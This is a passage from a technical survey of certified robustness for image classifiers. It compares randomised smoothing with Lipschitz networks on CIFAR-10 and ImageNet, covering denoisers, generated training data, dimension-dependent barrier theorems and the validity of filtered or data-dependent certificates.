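The rerun is a weak baseline because its classifier was much smaller than the original one. Carlini and colleagues' own figures of 71.1% and 54.3% are higher than Lei and colleagues' best results at radii 0.5 and 1.0. From radius 1.5 upwards, the larger single network also outperforms the original, with about a fifth of the parameters. The 85-fold saving is an average over several methods, some of them very slow. The smaller network was about 39 times faster than the rerun, taking 6 seconds per image instead of nearly 4 minutes when both used 10,000 copies.

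Lei and colleagues also tested the effect of size by training networks with 25, 90 and 177 million parameters. Certified accuracy rose with size and with the number of images per training step. Going from 90 to 177 million parameters added 5.6 points at radius 1.0 but only 1.0 point at radius 0.5. They conclude that performance has not levelled off. The data support this over the range they tested, but they tested only three sizes, and with 500 test images each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2 points.

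### Errors that the denoiser passes on

The weak results at large radii turned out to be partly fixable without a larger model. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, traced them to mistakes in estimating the noise. A one-step denoiser makes an estimate ε̂ of the noise ε and subtracts it, so the classifier receives

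x + σε − σε̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂).

The image that reaches the classifier therefore contains the denoiser's error multiplied by σ. An ordinary classifier is not trained on such images, a mismatch called covariate shift.

Carlini and colleagues had already tried fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8% for a network with 36 million parameters trained only on CIFAR-10 images. A vision transformer with 87 million parameters, pretrained on a much larger dataset but not fine-tuned, reached 63.0%. Fine-tuning thus made up for a smaller network and much less data.

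Hedayatnia and colleagues made the fine-tuning harder. For each training image, they adjusted random noise to maximise the classifier's loss on the denoised image, then trained the classifier on the result. They tested an 87-million-parameter classifier on ImageNet.

| Classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
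| Fine-tuned with random noise | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned with adversarial noise | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

These figures come from only 100 images, so each has a standard error of up to 5 points, and the smaller differences between rows may be due to chance. The rise from 13% to 29% at radius 3.0 is too large to dismiss as chance. Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies, as Carlini and colleagues did on ImageNet, so the number of copies cannot explain the improvement.

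The two reruns of the original method also give conflicting evidence on how much the classifier's size matters. Lei and colleagues got 41.4% at radius 1.0 with a classifier of about 90 million parameters, which suggests that the original 305-million-parameter classifier contributed a lot. Hedayatnia and colleagues used a different classifier of nearly the same size as Lei's and got 54%, about the same as the original. How the classifier was pretrained may therefore matter more than its number of parameters, although a test on 100 images is too small to be sure.

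*Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives similar evidence about noise and model quality. It keeps the noisy front end of PixelDP, the earliest certified defence on ImageNet, and compares two classifiers behind it, the original Inception network and a stronger vision transformer. The transformer was 3.3 points more accurate both without noise and with Gaussian noise calibrated for an ℓ2 change of 0.1, but only 1.0 point more accurate with noise calibrated for a change of 1.0. These figures are for accuracy, not certified accuracy, but they suggest that heavy noise removes most of the benefit of a better classifier. Yan and colleagues instead describe the result as a shift of the whole curve.

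### A Lipschitz network with two billion parameters

Large Lipschitz networks with orthogonal layers used to take a lot of compute to train, because every training step required computing gradients through the conversion from an unconstrained matrix to an orthogonal one. For LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues removed this conversion and used an optimiser that keeps the matrices orthogonal.

The orthogonal matrices of a given size form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices. An ordinary gradient step follows a straight line and so leaves the surface. LipNeXt's optimiser discards the part of the gradient that points away from the surface, then updates the matrix X by

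X_new = X·exp(Δ),

where Δ is a small skew-symmetric matrix computed from the remaining gradient. Since exp(Δ) is orthogonal, X stays orthogonal too and never leaves the surface.

Computing matrix exponentials exactly would be slow, but large networks learn in tiny steps, so a few terms of the series are enough. For example, if Δ has rows (0, 0.03) and (−0.03, 0), stopping at I + Δ + Δ²/2 gives a matrix whose rows have length 1.0000001 instead of 1. These errors build up over thousands of steps, so after each pass through the training data the optimiser replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

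Convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, were the other obstacle. For example, a convolution that averages each value with its neighbour turns the row 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros, so the network can no longer distinguish this row from a blank one. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves the size of every change only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, reverses its sign.

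LipNeXt therefore uses shifts directly. In each block, an orthogonal matrix mixes the channels, a quarter of them shift by one position (a sixteenth in each of four directions), and the transposed matrix undoes the mixing. On CIFAR-10, removing the shifts reduced certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%, because the network could no longer relate one part of the image to another. Shifting every channel reduced it to 67.4%. Brau and colleagues say it is still an open question whether true convolution kernels can be optimised on a manifold in the same way.

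These changes made training much faster for a network of a given size. On eight H100 graphics processors, a LipNeXt network with a billion parameters takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet. BRONet, an earlier Lipschitz network with 86 million parameters, takes 10.5 minutes. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with a separate LipNeXt network trained for each of the two radii.

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1.0 |
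|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 40.3% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 41.2% | 22.4% |

Increasing LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy by 0.9 points at the smaller radius and 1.3 at the larger. At 36/255, BRONet with generated training images slightly outperformed a LipNeXt network more than ten times its size.

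For a more systematic test, Hu and colleagues trained networks on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They fixed the depth at 32 layers and varied the width (the number of channels). The parameter counts in the table are approximate.

| Width | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 130 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
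| 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

The model in each row has about twice as many parameters as the one above, and each doubling adds between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy. The gains show no sign of shrinking over this sixteenfold range.

Adding layers, by contrast, stops helping after a point. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy rises from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.2% with 32 and 26.9% with 64, but is 26.8% with 128. Among networks with a billion parameters, the one with 32 layers did best. A network with 8 very wide layers certified 28.6%, and one with 128 narrow layers certified 28.9%. Adding width is therefore a better way to enlarge LipNeXt than adding depth.

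### Robust overfitting and generated images

On small datasets, a larger network can be less robust. Hu and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images. They attributed it to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones. They found that adding images from a diffusion model to the training data solved the problem.

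| Training images | Parameters | Clean | Radius 36/255 | Radius 72/255 | Radius 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| Real only | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Real and generated | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| Real and generated | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

When trained only on real images, the larger network scores higher than the smaller one on clean images and at the smallest radius, but lower at the other two radii. Adding generated images raises its score by 11.6 points at radius 108/255, and doubling its size again improves every score.

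The idea of training on generated images came from adversarial training. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) trained generative models on the original training images alone and used their output to improve uncertified robustness. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to deterministic certified defences. It tested four existing network designs, trained on batches that were 70% generated and 30% real.

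The table shows how the amount of data and the length of training interact for one of their networks, a 40-layer orthogonal network called LOT. It gives the network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. An epoch is a round of training on 50,000 images.

| Generated images available | 200 epochs | 400 epochs | 600 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.53% | 64.47% | 64.39% |
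| 1 million | 67.34% | 68.39% | 68.93% |
| 5 million | 67.47% | 68.66% | 69.05% |
| 10 million | 67.58% | 68.51% | 69.03% |

Training for longer raises certified accuracy by about 1.5 points with generated images, but not at all without them. The number of generated images hardly matters beyond the first million, even though a network trained for 600 epochs sees each of those million images about 21 times. The networks with the largest gap between training and test accuracy gained most. Altstidl and colleagues infer that generated images help by closing this gap, and that more images add little once it has closed.

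For ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, their best network certified 41.78% of CIFAR-10 images, up from 39.72% for the best network of the same design trained without generated images. They did not try larger ℓ∞ networks, because the computation these designs need grows with the square of their width.

Altstidl and colleagues also report that robust overfitting was "not an issue" in their experiments. This and Hu and colleagues' result can both be true, because the two groups measured different things. Altstidl and colleagues compared the best and last epochs of each training run and found an average difference below 0.5 points. Hu and colleagues compared networks of different sizes, and certified accuracy fell only at 72/255 and 108/255, while Altstidl and colleagues used 36/255 in their ℓ2 tests.

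A model trained on 50,000 images can generate data that helps another network learn. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) suggests that generated images help because they are easier to classify on average. A network that must be robust has limited capacity to fit unusual examples, so having fewer of them leaves more capacity for placing a robust boundary between the classes. Training on generated images alone worked less well than training on a mixture of real and generated images, but in Altstidl and colleagues' tests it still worked better than training on real images alone.

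### A ceiling from overlapping classes

Even unlimited data and computing power might not bring certified accuracy close to 100%. Some images are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier would make some errors, called the Bayes error. Requiring robustness raises this minimum. Suppose inputs are single numbers, with class A spread evenly from 0 to 1 and class B from 1 to 2. A classifier that switches from A to B at 1 is always right, but at a radius of 0.1 it is not robust for inputs between 0.9 and 1.1. Those inputs are a tenth of the total, and no other classifier does better, so certified accuracy cannot exceed 90%.

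Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, estimated a ceiling of 67.49% on certified accuracy for CIFAR-10. By their account, the best certified accuracy rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, which left less than 5 points to gain. If the estimate is right, slow progress would be due more to the data than to the methods. But the ceiling applies to one norm and radius, and it falls as the radius grows, so 67.49% is not a general limit for CIFAR-10. The estimate also depends on how much the classes overlap, which researchers have to infer from a finite set of labelled images.

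The ceiling is higher if a classifier only has to keep its answer for most of the points around an input. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) shows that the minimum error is then at least the Bayes error for full robustness within a much smaller neighbourhood. The stricter ceiling still applies to smoothed classifiers, as it does to Lipschitz networks, because smoothing certificates cover every change within the radius and are probabilistic only in how they estimate the vote.

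### Smoothing and Lipschitz networks at the same radius

ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 offers a direct comparison between the two approaches.

| | Carlini and colleagues | Lei and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Smoothing | Smoothing | Lipschitz network |
| Parameters | 857 million | 177 million | 2 billion |
| Training data beyond ImageNet | Yes | No | No |
| Clean accuracy | 77.1% | 68.2% | 41.0% |
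| Certified accuracy | 54.3% | 51.2% | 22.4% |
| Guarantee | Probabilistic | Probabilistic | Deterministic |
| Network runs per certificate | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 |

Smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as LipNeXt. Neither extra data nor size can explain this, since Lei and colleagues used only ImageNet and a network less than a tenth the size of LipNeXt. A more likely cause is that LipNeXt has to restrict every layer, while smoothing does not. LipNeXt's low clean accuracy fits this.

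Smoothing is also ahead at 36/255, the small radius typically used in papers on Lipschitz networks. A certificate at radius 0.5 also holds at 36/255, so Carlini and colleagues, who certified 71.1% of inputs at 0.5, certified at least that share at 36/255. LipNeXt certified 41.2% at that radius. In late 2026, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* still judged that smoothing scales better to large datasets and models than verifiers and exact certificates do, and that it certifies more inputs.

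Results are closer on CIFAR-10. Trained with generated images, the largest LipNeXt network certified 81.7% at radius 36/255 (about 0.14). Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned transformer had a clean accuracy of 91.2% and certified 79.3% at radius 0.25, so its score at 36/255 lies between those figures. The two methods may be about level at this radius, and LipNeXt's guarantee is deterministic and takes a single run. Smoothing leads again at larger radii. The transformer certified 65.5% at radius 0.5, while LipNeXt certified 55.8% at the smaller radius of 108/255 (about 0.42).

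Greater size alone is unlikely to close the gap on ImageNet. LipNeXt's accuracy has kept rising as the network widens, but slowly. If every doubling of parameters added 1.8 points, as in the 400-class tests, LipNeXt would need almost 18 doublings, or a network about 200,000 times larger, to go from 22.4% to 54.3% at radius 1.0. Better data is more promising, since generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy on ImageNet by about 3 points without any increase in size. Hu and colleagues did not use generated images in their ImageNet tests, and they leave training on large collections of captioned images to future work.

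For smoothing, too, the largest recent gains came from better pretrained models and fine-tuning, and it is less clear how much model size contributes by itself. Lei and colleagues' curve is still rising at its endpoint of 177 million parameters.

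## Do high-dimensional inputs defeat smoothing?

Smoothing certifies more ImageNet images than Lipschitz networks do, but those results are for ℓ2 changes. The number of coordinates matters much more for ℓ∞ changes, because an ℓ∞ change of size ε can move all d coordinates by ε, which gives it an ℓ2 length of ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d.

A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 coordinates, and the square root of that is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 1/388, or about 0.66/255, which is less than one grey level. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) write in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that the usual tests allow changes of 8 or 16 levels.

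| Images | Coordinates | ℓ∞ radius guaranteed by an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 | ℓ2 radius needed for 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 9.1/255 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 4.6/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.66/255 | 12.2 |

Sampling 100,000 noisy copies limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ. A radius of 12.2 would therefore need a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. The ImageNet experiments described so far went no higher than σ = 1.0 and a radius of 3.0, which guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 2/255.

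Gaussian noise protects exactly an ℓ2 ball, but Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might work for other norms. In 2020, three groups showed that no other noise can remove the dependence on √d for ℓ∞ perturbations.

### Three barrier theorems

All three results cover the family of ℓp norms, (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + …)^(1/p). Setting p = 2 gives the ℓ2 norm, and the norm approaches ℓ∞ as p grows.

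Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, assume that the noise is i.i.d., meaning that each coordinate gets an independent draw from the same distribution. That distribution must be continuous and symmetric around zero, but it can otherwise have any shape. Let σ be its standard deviation, and let p₁ and p₂ be the vote shares of the top two classes, with p₁ at least one half. Then the largest ℓp radius that anyone can certify from the vote shares is at most

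(σ/(2√2)) · d^(1/p − 1/2) · (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂).

For the ℓ2 norm, the exponent of d is zero, so the bound does not depend on the dimension. For the ℓ∞ norm, the exponent is −1/2, so the bound shrinks as 1/√d.

The proof uses a base classifier that adds up all the coordinates. With 10,000 coordinates and σ = 0.5, the sum of the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √10,000 = 50, and it is close to normal whatever the shape of the noise in each coordinate. If the classifier returns A unless the sum rises by more than 100, A wins about 97.7% of the vote. An attacker who raises every coordinate by 0.01 raises the sum by 100, which brings the vote to a tie. Each change is tiny compared with the noise in that coordinate, but the total change grows in proportion to d, while the standard deviation of the summed noise grows only in proportion to √d.

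Gaussian noise already achieves the same dependence on d, so other i.i.d. noise can improve on it only by a constant factor. At a vote of 99.9% to 0.1%, that factor is at most about 7. For a family that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, Kumar and colleagues proved a tighter bound that limits the factor to about 3.4. By this bound, certifying an ImageNet image at 8/255 with noise from that family requires a σ of at least 1.0, even if 99.99% of the noisy copies agree.

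Blum and colleagues do not assume i.i.d. noise. They suppose instead that a guarantee of radius ε holds for every possible base classifier whenever the top class leads by more than δ. They prove that for p above 2, at least 99% of the coordinates must then have a noise variance of order

ε² · d^(1 − 2/p) · (1 − δ)/δ².

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the noise variance has to grow in proportion to the input dimension d. Pixel values have a fixed range, so in large enough images the noise obscures the content.

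The proof compares the distribution of noisy copies of an input with the same distribution after an attack has shifted it. If some test could distinguish the two too well, that test could serve as a base classifier and the guarantee would fail. The two distributions must therefore overlap heavily for every permitted shift. The longest permitted shifts have ℓ2 length ε√d, and maintaining the overlap under such a shift takes noise with a comparable standard deviation in that direction. At least d/2 of these directions are mutually orthogonal. Summing the variances over them gives a total of order ε²d², or an average of order ε²d per coordinate.

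This theorem shows how the required noise grows, but it is a weak guide to how much noise images of a particular size need. For an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on ImageNet and a vote of 99% to 1%, the explicit constant in the proof gives a minimum average noise variance equivalent to a σ of only about 0.06, whereas Gaussian smoothing actually needs a σ of about 5.2. Only the tighter bound for particular noise families comes close to ruling out useful certificates at this size.

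Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved the most general of the three results. It even allows the noise distribution to vary arbitrarily from one input to another. They require two properties of a smoothing scheme:

- **Robustness:** if a class wins at least a share 1/2 + s of the vote at x, it still wins at least half at every point within a distance ε.
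- **Accuracy:** for any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier has vote shares at the two inputs that differ by at least t.

If s is less than a fixed fraction of t, then ε is at most a constant times d^(1/p − 1/2) for p above 2, and at most a constant for smaller p.

The proof treats smoothing as a map from inputs to probability distributions. The map must keep nearby inputs close together for robustness and distant inputs apart for accuracy. No such map can do both well when the inputs are high-dimensional and distance is measured in the ℓ∞ norm. If d changes each alter a different coordinate by 1, their sum with random signs has an ℓ2 length of √d but an ℓ∞ length of only 1. Among distributions, the corresponding sums have to grow roughly as √d, so the map must badly distort some distances.

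The shape of the noise does matter for other norms. For the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, Yang and colleagues found that the best noise has a cube-shaped distribution. On ImageNet at an ℓ1 radius of 1.0, uniform noise raised certified accuracy to 49%, from an earlier 40% with Laplace noise. For the ℓ∞ norm, cube-shaped noise does much worse than Gaussian noise, even though the ℓ∞ ball is itself a cube. Kumar and colleagues' bound for uniform noise is 2√3·σ/d, which is about 0.006/255 for an ImageNet image at σ = 1.0.

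### What the theorems leave open

The theorems limit what one can prove from vote shares, not how robust a smoothed classifier is. Yang and colleagues point out that a certificate could use more information about the base classifier. An existing method did this by measuring many properties of the classifier's output under noise, but it was 100 times slower than ordinary certification. Their theorem also covers only two classes, so it might not apply to a method that used many classes. Current methods compare only the top two, so the barrier applies to them, though not to bound propagation, which uses the network's weights.

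None of the theorems implies that ℓ2 certificates get worse as images get larger. Yet *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) states that the ℓ2 radius shrinks as 1/√d, based on a bound of 5/√d times the radius of a ball that holds nearly all of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that ball's radius is about σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ at any dimension. The paper's graph of the decline sets σ to 1/√d, so the radius shrinks there because the noise is reduced, and it does not shrink if σ stays fixed.

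### Larger images tolerate more noise

Cohen and colleagues anticipated the concern about dimension and compared the same photograph at 56 × 56 and 224 × 224 pixels, both with noise of σ = 0.5. The larger version is much easier to recognise, so a classifier for larger images can use more noise and certify larger ℓ2 radii.

Larger images can tolerate more noise because averaging neighbouring pixels reduces it. Replacing each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image with its average gives a 56 × 56 image. The average of 16 independent noise values has a quarter of their standard deviation, so noise with σ = 0.5 in the large image becomes noise with σ = 0.125 in the small one. In general, making an image k times wider and taller multiplies √d by k, but it also allows σ to be k times larger. The certified ℓ2 radius can then grow by a factor of k, which keeps the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius the same.

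This does not contradict the barrier theorems. Blum and colleagues prove that the noise must grow as √d, and here the image can tolerate that growth. Yang and colleagues' accuracy condition fails here. Under the ℓ∞ norm, two images are 1 apart even if they differ in only one coordinate, which has its lowest value in one image and its highest in the other. The condition requires smoothing to preserve that difference, but a dog classifier can safely ignore it. For large photographs, the condition is therefore stricter than the task requires, though Yang and colleagues call it very mild.

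The argument holds only if the extra pixels repeat what a smaller image already shows. If the class depends on fine detail, such as the texture of an animal's fur, averaging removes that detail along with the noise. Even when the argument holds, averaging only keeps the ℓ∞ radius from shrinking and does not raise it to 8/255.

Published results suggest the benefit is only partial. An ℓ∞ radius of about 2/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 3.0 on ImageNet and 0.43 on CIFAR-10. Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of ImageNet images at a radius of 3.0, but 43% of CIFAR-10 images at the slightly larger radius of 0.5. ImageNet also has 100 times as many classes, so dimension does not explain the whole difference. A fair test would compare the same images and classes at several resolutions.

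### A second noise distribution

Double sampling drops the assumption that only the vote under a single noise distribution is known. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) classify inputs by the usual vote but also measure how often the base classifier is correct under a second noise distribution, which excludes long noise vectors.

This rules out the worst case that the ordinary radius allows for. If we know only that 99% of noisy copies get the right label, the errors might all lie beyond a flat boundary only about 2.3σ away. Such a boundary would also cause errors among the shorter noise vectors. If the second test finds none, the errors must lie further out, and the attacker has to move the input further to reach them.

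To prove a large gain, Li and colleagues assume that the base classifier makes no errors on noise vectors shorter than a certain length. For a suitable noise distribution and large enough d, double sampling then certifies an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d. Dividing by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ, which does not depend on the dimension. If d is large enough for the theorem to apply to ImageNet images, the ℓ2 radius is at least 7.8σ, about twice the limit of 3.8σ that sampling places on the ordinary method. The ℓ∞ radius would be about 2.6/255 at σ = 0.5, and reaching 8/255 would take a σ of about 1.6.

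The weak point is the assumption of no errors. Li and colleagues found that a well-trained ImageNet classifier may satisfy it for a substantial share of images, but a finite sample can show only that errors are rare. In practice, their method does not rely on the assumption and computes a radius from confidence bounds on both votes. With 100,000 samples, it certified larger radii than the ordinary method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With 200,000 to 800,000 samples, the radius grew with the dimension, as the theory predicts. This is the most direct way past the barrier, but it allows large ℓ∞ certificates only for classifiers whose errors lie mostly far from the input.

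### Projecting or splitting the image

Another option is to reduce the number of dimensions before adding noise. Projected randomised smoothing, which Samuel Pfrommer and others proposed in 2023, first projects the input onto a lower-dimensional space. Changes at right angles to that space then have no effect, however large, so the certified region extends much further in those directions. This drops the assumption that the base classifier may depend on every direction of the input.

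Xia and colleagues describe the gain as a larger certified volume, but in high dimensions a much larger volume can mean almost the same radius. In 150,528 dimensions, increasing a ball's radius by 0.01% multiplies its volume by more than three million. A projection also may not help against ℓ∞ changes. If it preserves overall brightness, an attacker can brighten every pixel by ε, and the projected change still has an ℓ2 length of ε√d. Averaging 4 × 4 blocks is also a projection, and it gives the same ℓ∞ radius as adding four times as much noise to the full image and then averaging.

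Xia and colleagues split the image instead. They call their method Dual Randomized Smoothing, the name that Sun and colleagues used a year later for choosing the noise level separately for each input. The 2024 method divides every 2 × 2 block of pixels along its diagonals, which produces two sub-images with half the pixels each. A separate classifier votes on noisy copies of each sub-image, and the method adds up the vote shares. If p and q are lower bounds on the top class's share in the two votes, the certified ℓ2 radius is

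R = (σ/√2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) + Φ⁻¹(q)).

When p and q are equal, this is √2 times the ordinary radius. The gain comes from restricting the base classifier so that neither half can use evidence from the other. An attacker has to divide the change between the halves, and if the split is even, the change to each half is only 1/√2 times as long as the whole change.

Xia and colleagues say that their limit on the radius falls as 1/√m + 1/√n, where m and n are the sizes of the two parts. With equal parts, this equals 2√2/√d, which still falls as 1/√d but has a better constant. At the same vote shares, the factor of √2 would raise the ℓ∞ radius in the opening example from 0.66/255 to 0.93/255.

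The table compares the two methods at noise levels that give nearly the same maximum radius: 0.25 and 0.5 for ordinary smoothing, and 0.18 and 0.36 for split images. Consistency training rewards a network for giving similar outputs on different noisy copies of an image.

| Test and training method | Smoothing | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noisy images | Ordinary | 42.4% | 22.2% | 9.9% |
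| CIFAR-10, noisy images | Split | 50.2% | 24.7% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | Ordinary | 57.2% | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | Split | 59.2% | 37.2% | 26.7% |
| ImageNet, noisy images | Ordinary | 48.4% | 38.0% | 28.4% |
| ImageNet, noisy images | Split | 52.0% | 38.4% | 25.4% |
| ImageNet, consistency | Ordinary | 54.0% | 42.2% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet, consistency | Split | 58.4% | 44.1% | 35.2% |

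Most of the gains are small, and with only 500 ImageNet images, differences of a few points may be due to chance. The averaging argument may explain why the gains are not larger. Each classifier receives half as many pixels with half the noise variance, so averaging over a region leaves about as much noise as before.

Xia and colleagues report larger gains with a diffusion denoiser, such as an increase from 46.2% to 53.4% on ImageNet at radius 0.5. But in those tests they recombined the two noisy halves for denoising, so each classifier's input depended on both halves. The proof requires the halves to stay separate. They justify this by saying that an attack on the classifier has little effect on the denoiser. That is an empirical assumption, so the higher figures are not proved certified accuracies.

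### Noise shaped to the data

Ordinary smoothing adds equally strong noise to every pixel, although some pixels matter more than others. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, drop the assumption of equal noise and give each pixel i its own noise level σᵢ and its own average offset. Dividing each coordinate by its noise level turns the problem back into ordinary smoothing. If ordinary smoothing with σ = 1 would certify a radius R at the same vote share, the new certificate covers every change δ with

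√((δ₁/σ₁)² + (δ₂/σ₂)² + …) < R.

This region is an ellipsoid, which extends furthest along the pixels with the most noise. The largest ℓ2 ball inside it has a radius of R times the smallest σᵢ. If half the pixels have σ = 0.25 and the rest have σ = 1.0, the certified ball is no larger than with 0.25 everywhere, for the same R. Uneven noise can still help if it makes the vote more decisive, but Yang and colleagues' theorem still applies because it covers noise of any shape.

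Hong and colleagues nevertheless report very large gains. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, they report 70% certified accuracy, compared with 32% for the better of two earlier smoothing methods. On ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 3.0, they report 43%, compared with 32% for the best earlier method in their table. The CIFAR-10 figure would be almost twice what interval-based training achieves, and close to the leading uncertified network's 73.71% accuracy under attack.

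These results do not describe a deployable defence. A small network computes the noise levels and offsets from the clean image, and the proof holds them fixed while the attacker changes the image. A deployed system would have to compute them from the altered image. Sun and colleagues' proof requires the noise levels and offsets to stay constant throughout the certified region, and Hong and colleagues do not show that they do.

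An extreme case shows how misleading such certificates can be. Suppose the small network classifies the clean image and encodes the class in the offset, for example as a bright mark in one corner. The base classifier could then use only the mark. With the offset fixed, no change to the image would alter the answer, and the certificate would be enormous. In reality, an attacker who fooled the small network would also change the mark. Hong and colleagues observed large offsets in their experiments, which they say compensate for the heavy noise.

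They also tested noise settings that are the same for every image, which avoids this problem. Settings learned from the whole dataset only modestly improved certified accuracy at a given radius, and a fixed pattern with less noise at the centre of the image slightly reduced it on CIFAR-10. Both did better when judged by the size of the whole ellipsoid.

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) aims to certify the ellipsoid itself. It estimates how the data vary near an input and certifies a region that extends furthest in the directions of that variation. This changes the perturbation set but does not remove the barrier for the ℓ∞ ball.

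### Restricting noise or attackers to feasible inputs

Gaussian noise often produces points that could not be real inputs, so a system might discard them before counting votes. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) studied this kind of filtering in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*. Filtering drops the assumption that every noisy copy counts, but it does not limit the attacker.

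Filtering can make the usual radius formula wrong. Suppose a filter discards 90% of the noisy copies, and 90% of the rest get label A. A then gets 90% of the vote, but only 9% of all noisy copies were kept and labelled A. The smoothing theorem applies to that 9%, because an attack can also change how many copies the filter keeps.

In a one-dimensional example, σ is 1 and the filter keeps only values below −1, which get label A, and values above 1, which get label B. At an input of −0.1, A gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Calculating each label's share out of all noisy copies, including those the filter discarded, gives the correct radius of 0.1.

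Khilji and colleagues proved that the usual formula still holds if the filter keeps a convex set, such as all images whose pixel values lie in the permitted range. For other filters, they offer certificates based on all the noisy copies, or on a proven limit on the spread of the copies the filter keeps.

In their tests, valid certificates for filtered votes covered fewer images than ordinary smoothing. On 2,000 CIFAR-10-style images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.2, the best filtered certificate covered 892 and ordinary smoothing covered 948. At radius 0.5, the figures were 381 and 529. They also examined a published filter that keeps only confident predictions. The usual formula appeared to certify 60.1% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, while a valid calculation gave 32.0% and ordinary smoothing gave 39.2%. They searched 128 images and confirmed 12 cases in which the label changed inside the supposedly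 certified radius.

Other researchers, including Voracek and Hein (2023) for ℓ1 certificates, have used the permitted range of pixel values to limit the attacker. This range does little to limit small ℓ∞ changes. A black pixel can still become 8 levels brighter and a white one 8 levels darker, so an attacker can change all 150,528 coordinates by the full amount, for an ℓ2 length of 12.2.

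## What does randomness contribute, and what does it cost?

Defences use randomness in two ways. A randomised ensemble draws one of several models at random to answer each query, so the same image can get different answers on different occasions. This random draw is supposed to provide the protection. An ideal smoothed classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, and randomness enters only when users estimate its vote from samples. This sampling is a drawback that users would avoid if they could.

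### Drawing the answer at random

The case for randomised ensembles comes from game theory. An attacker who knows which model the defender will use can change the input to fool that model. If the defender picks the model at random after the attacker has chosen the change, the attacker has to guess which model to target.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, modelled defence as a game in which one player picks a classifier and the other picks how to change each input. They penalised the attacker, either for each input changed or for the average size of the changes, to represent limits such as the risk of detection. They proved that for every deterministic classifier, some mixture of classifiers has a better worst case against such an attacker. They also trained a mixture on CIFAR-10. It had 55% accuracy under an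 ℓ∞ attack, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training, but these figures are empirical, since the mixture had no certificate.

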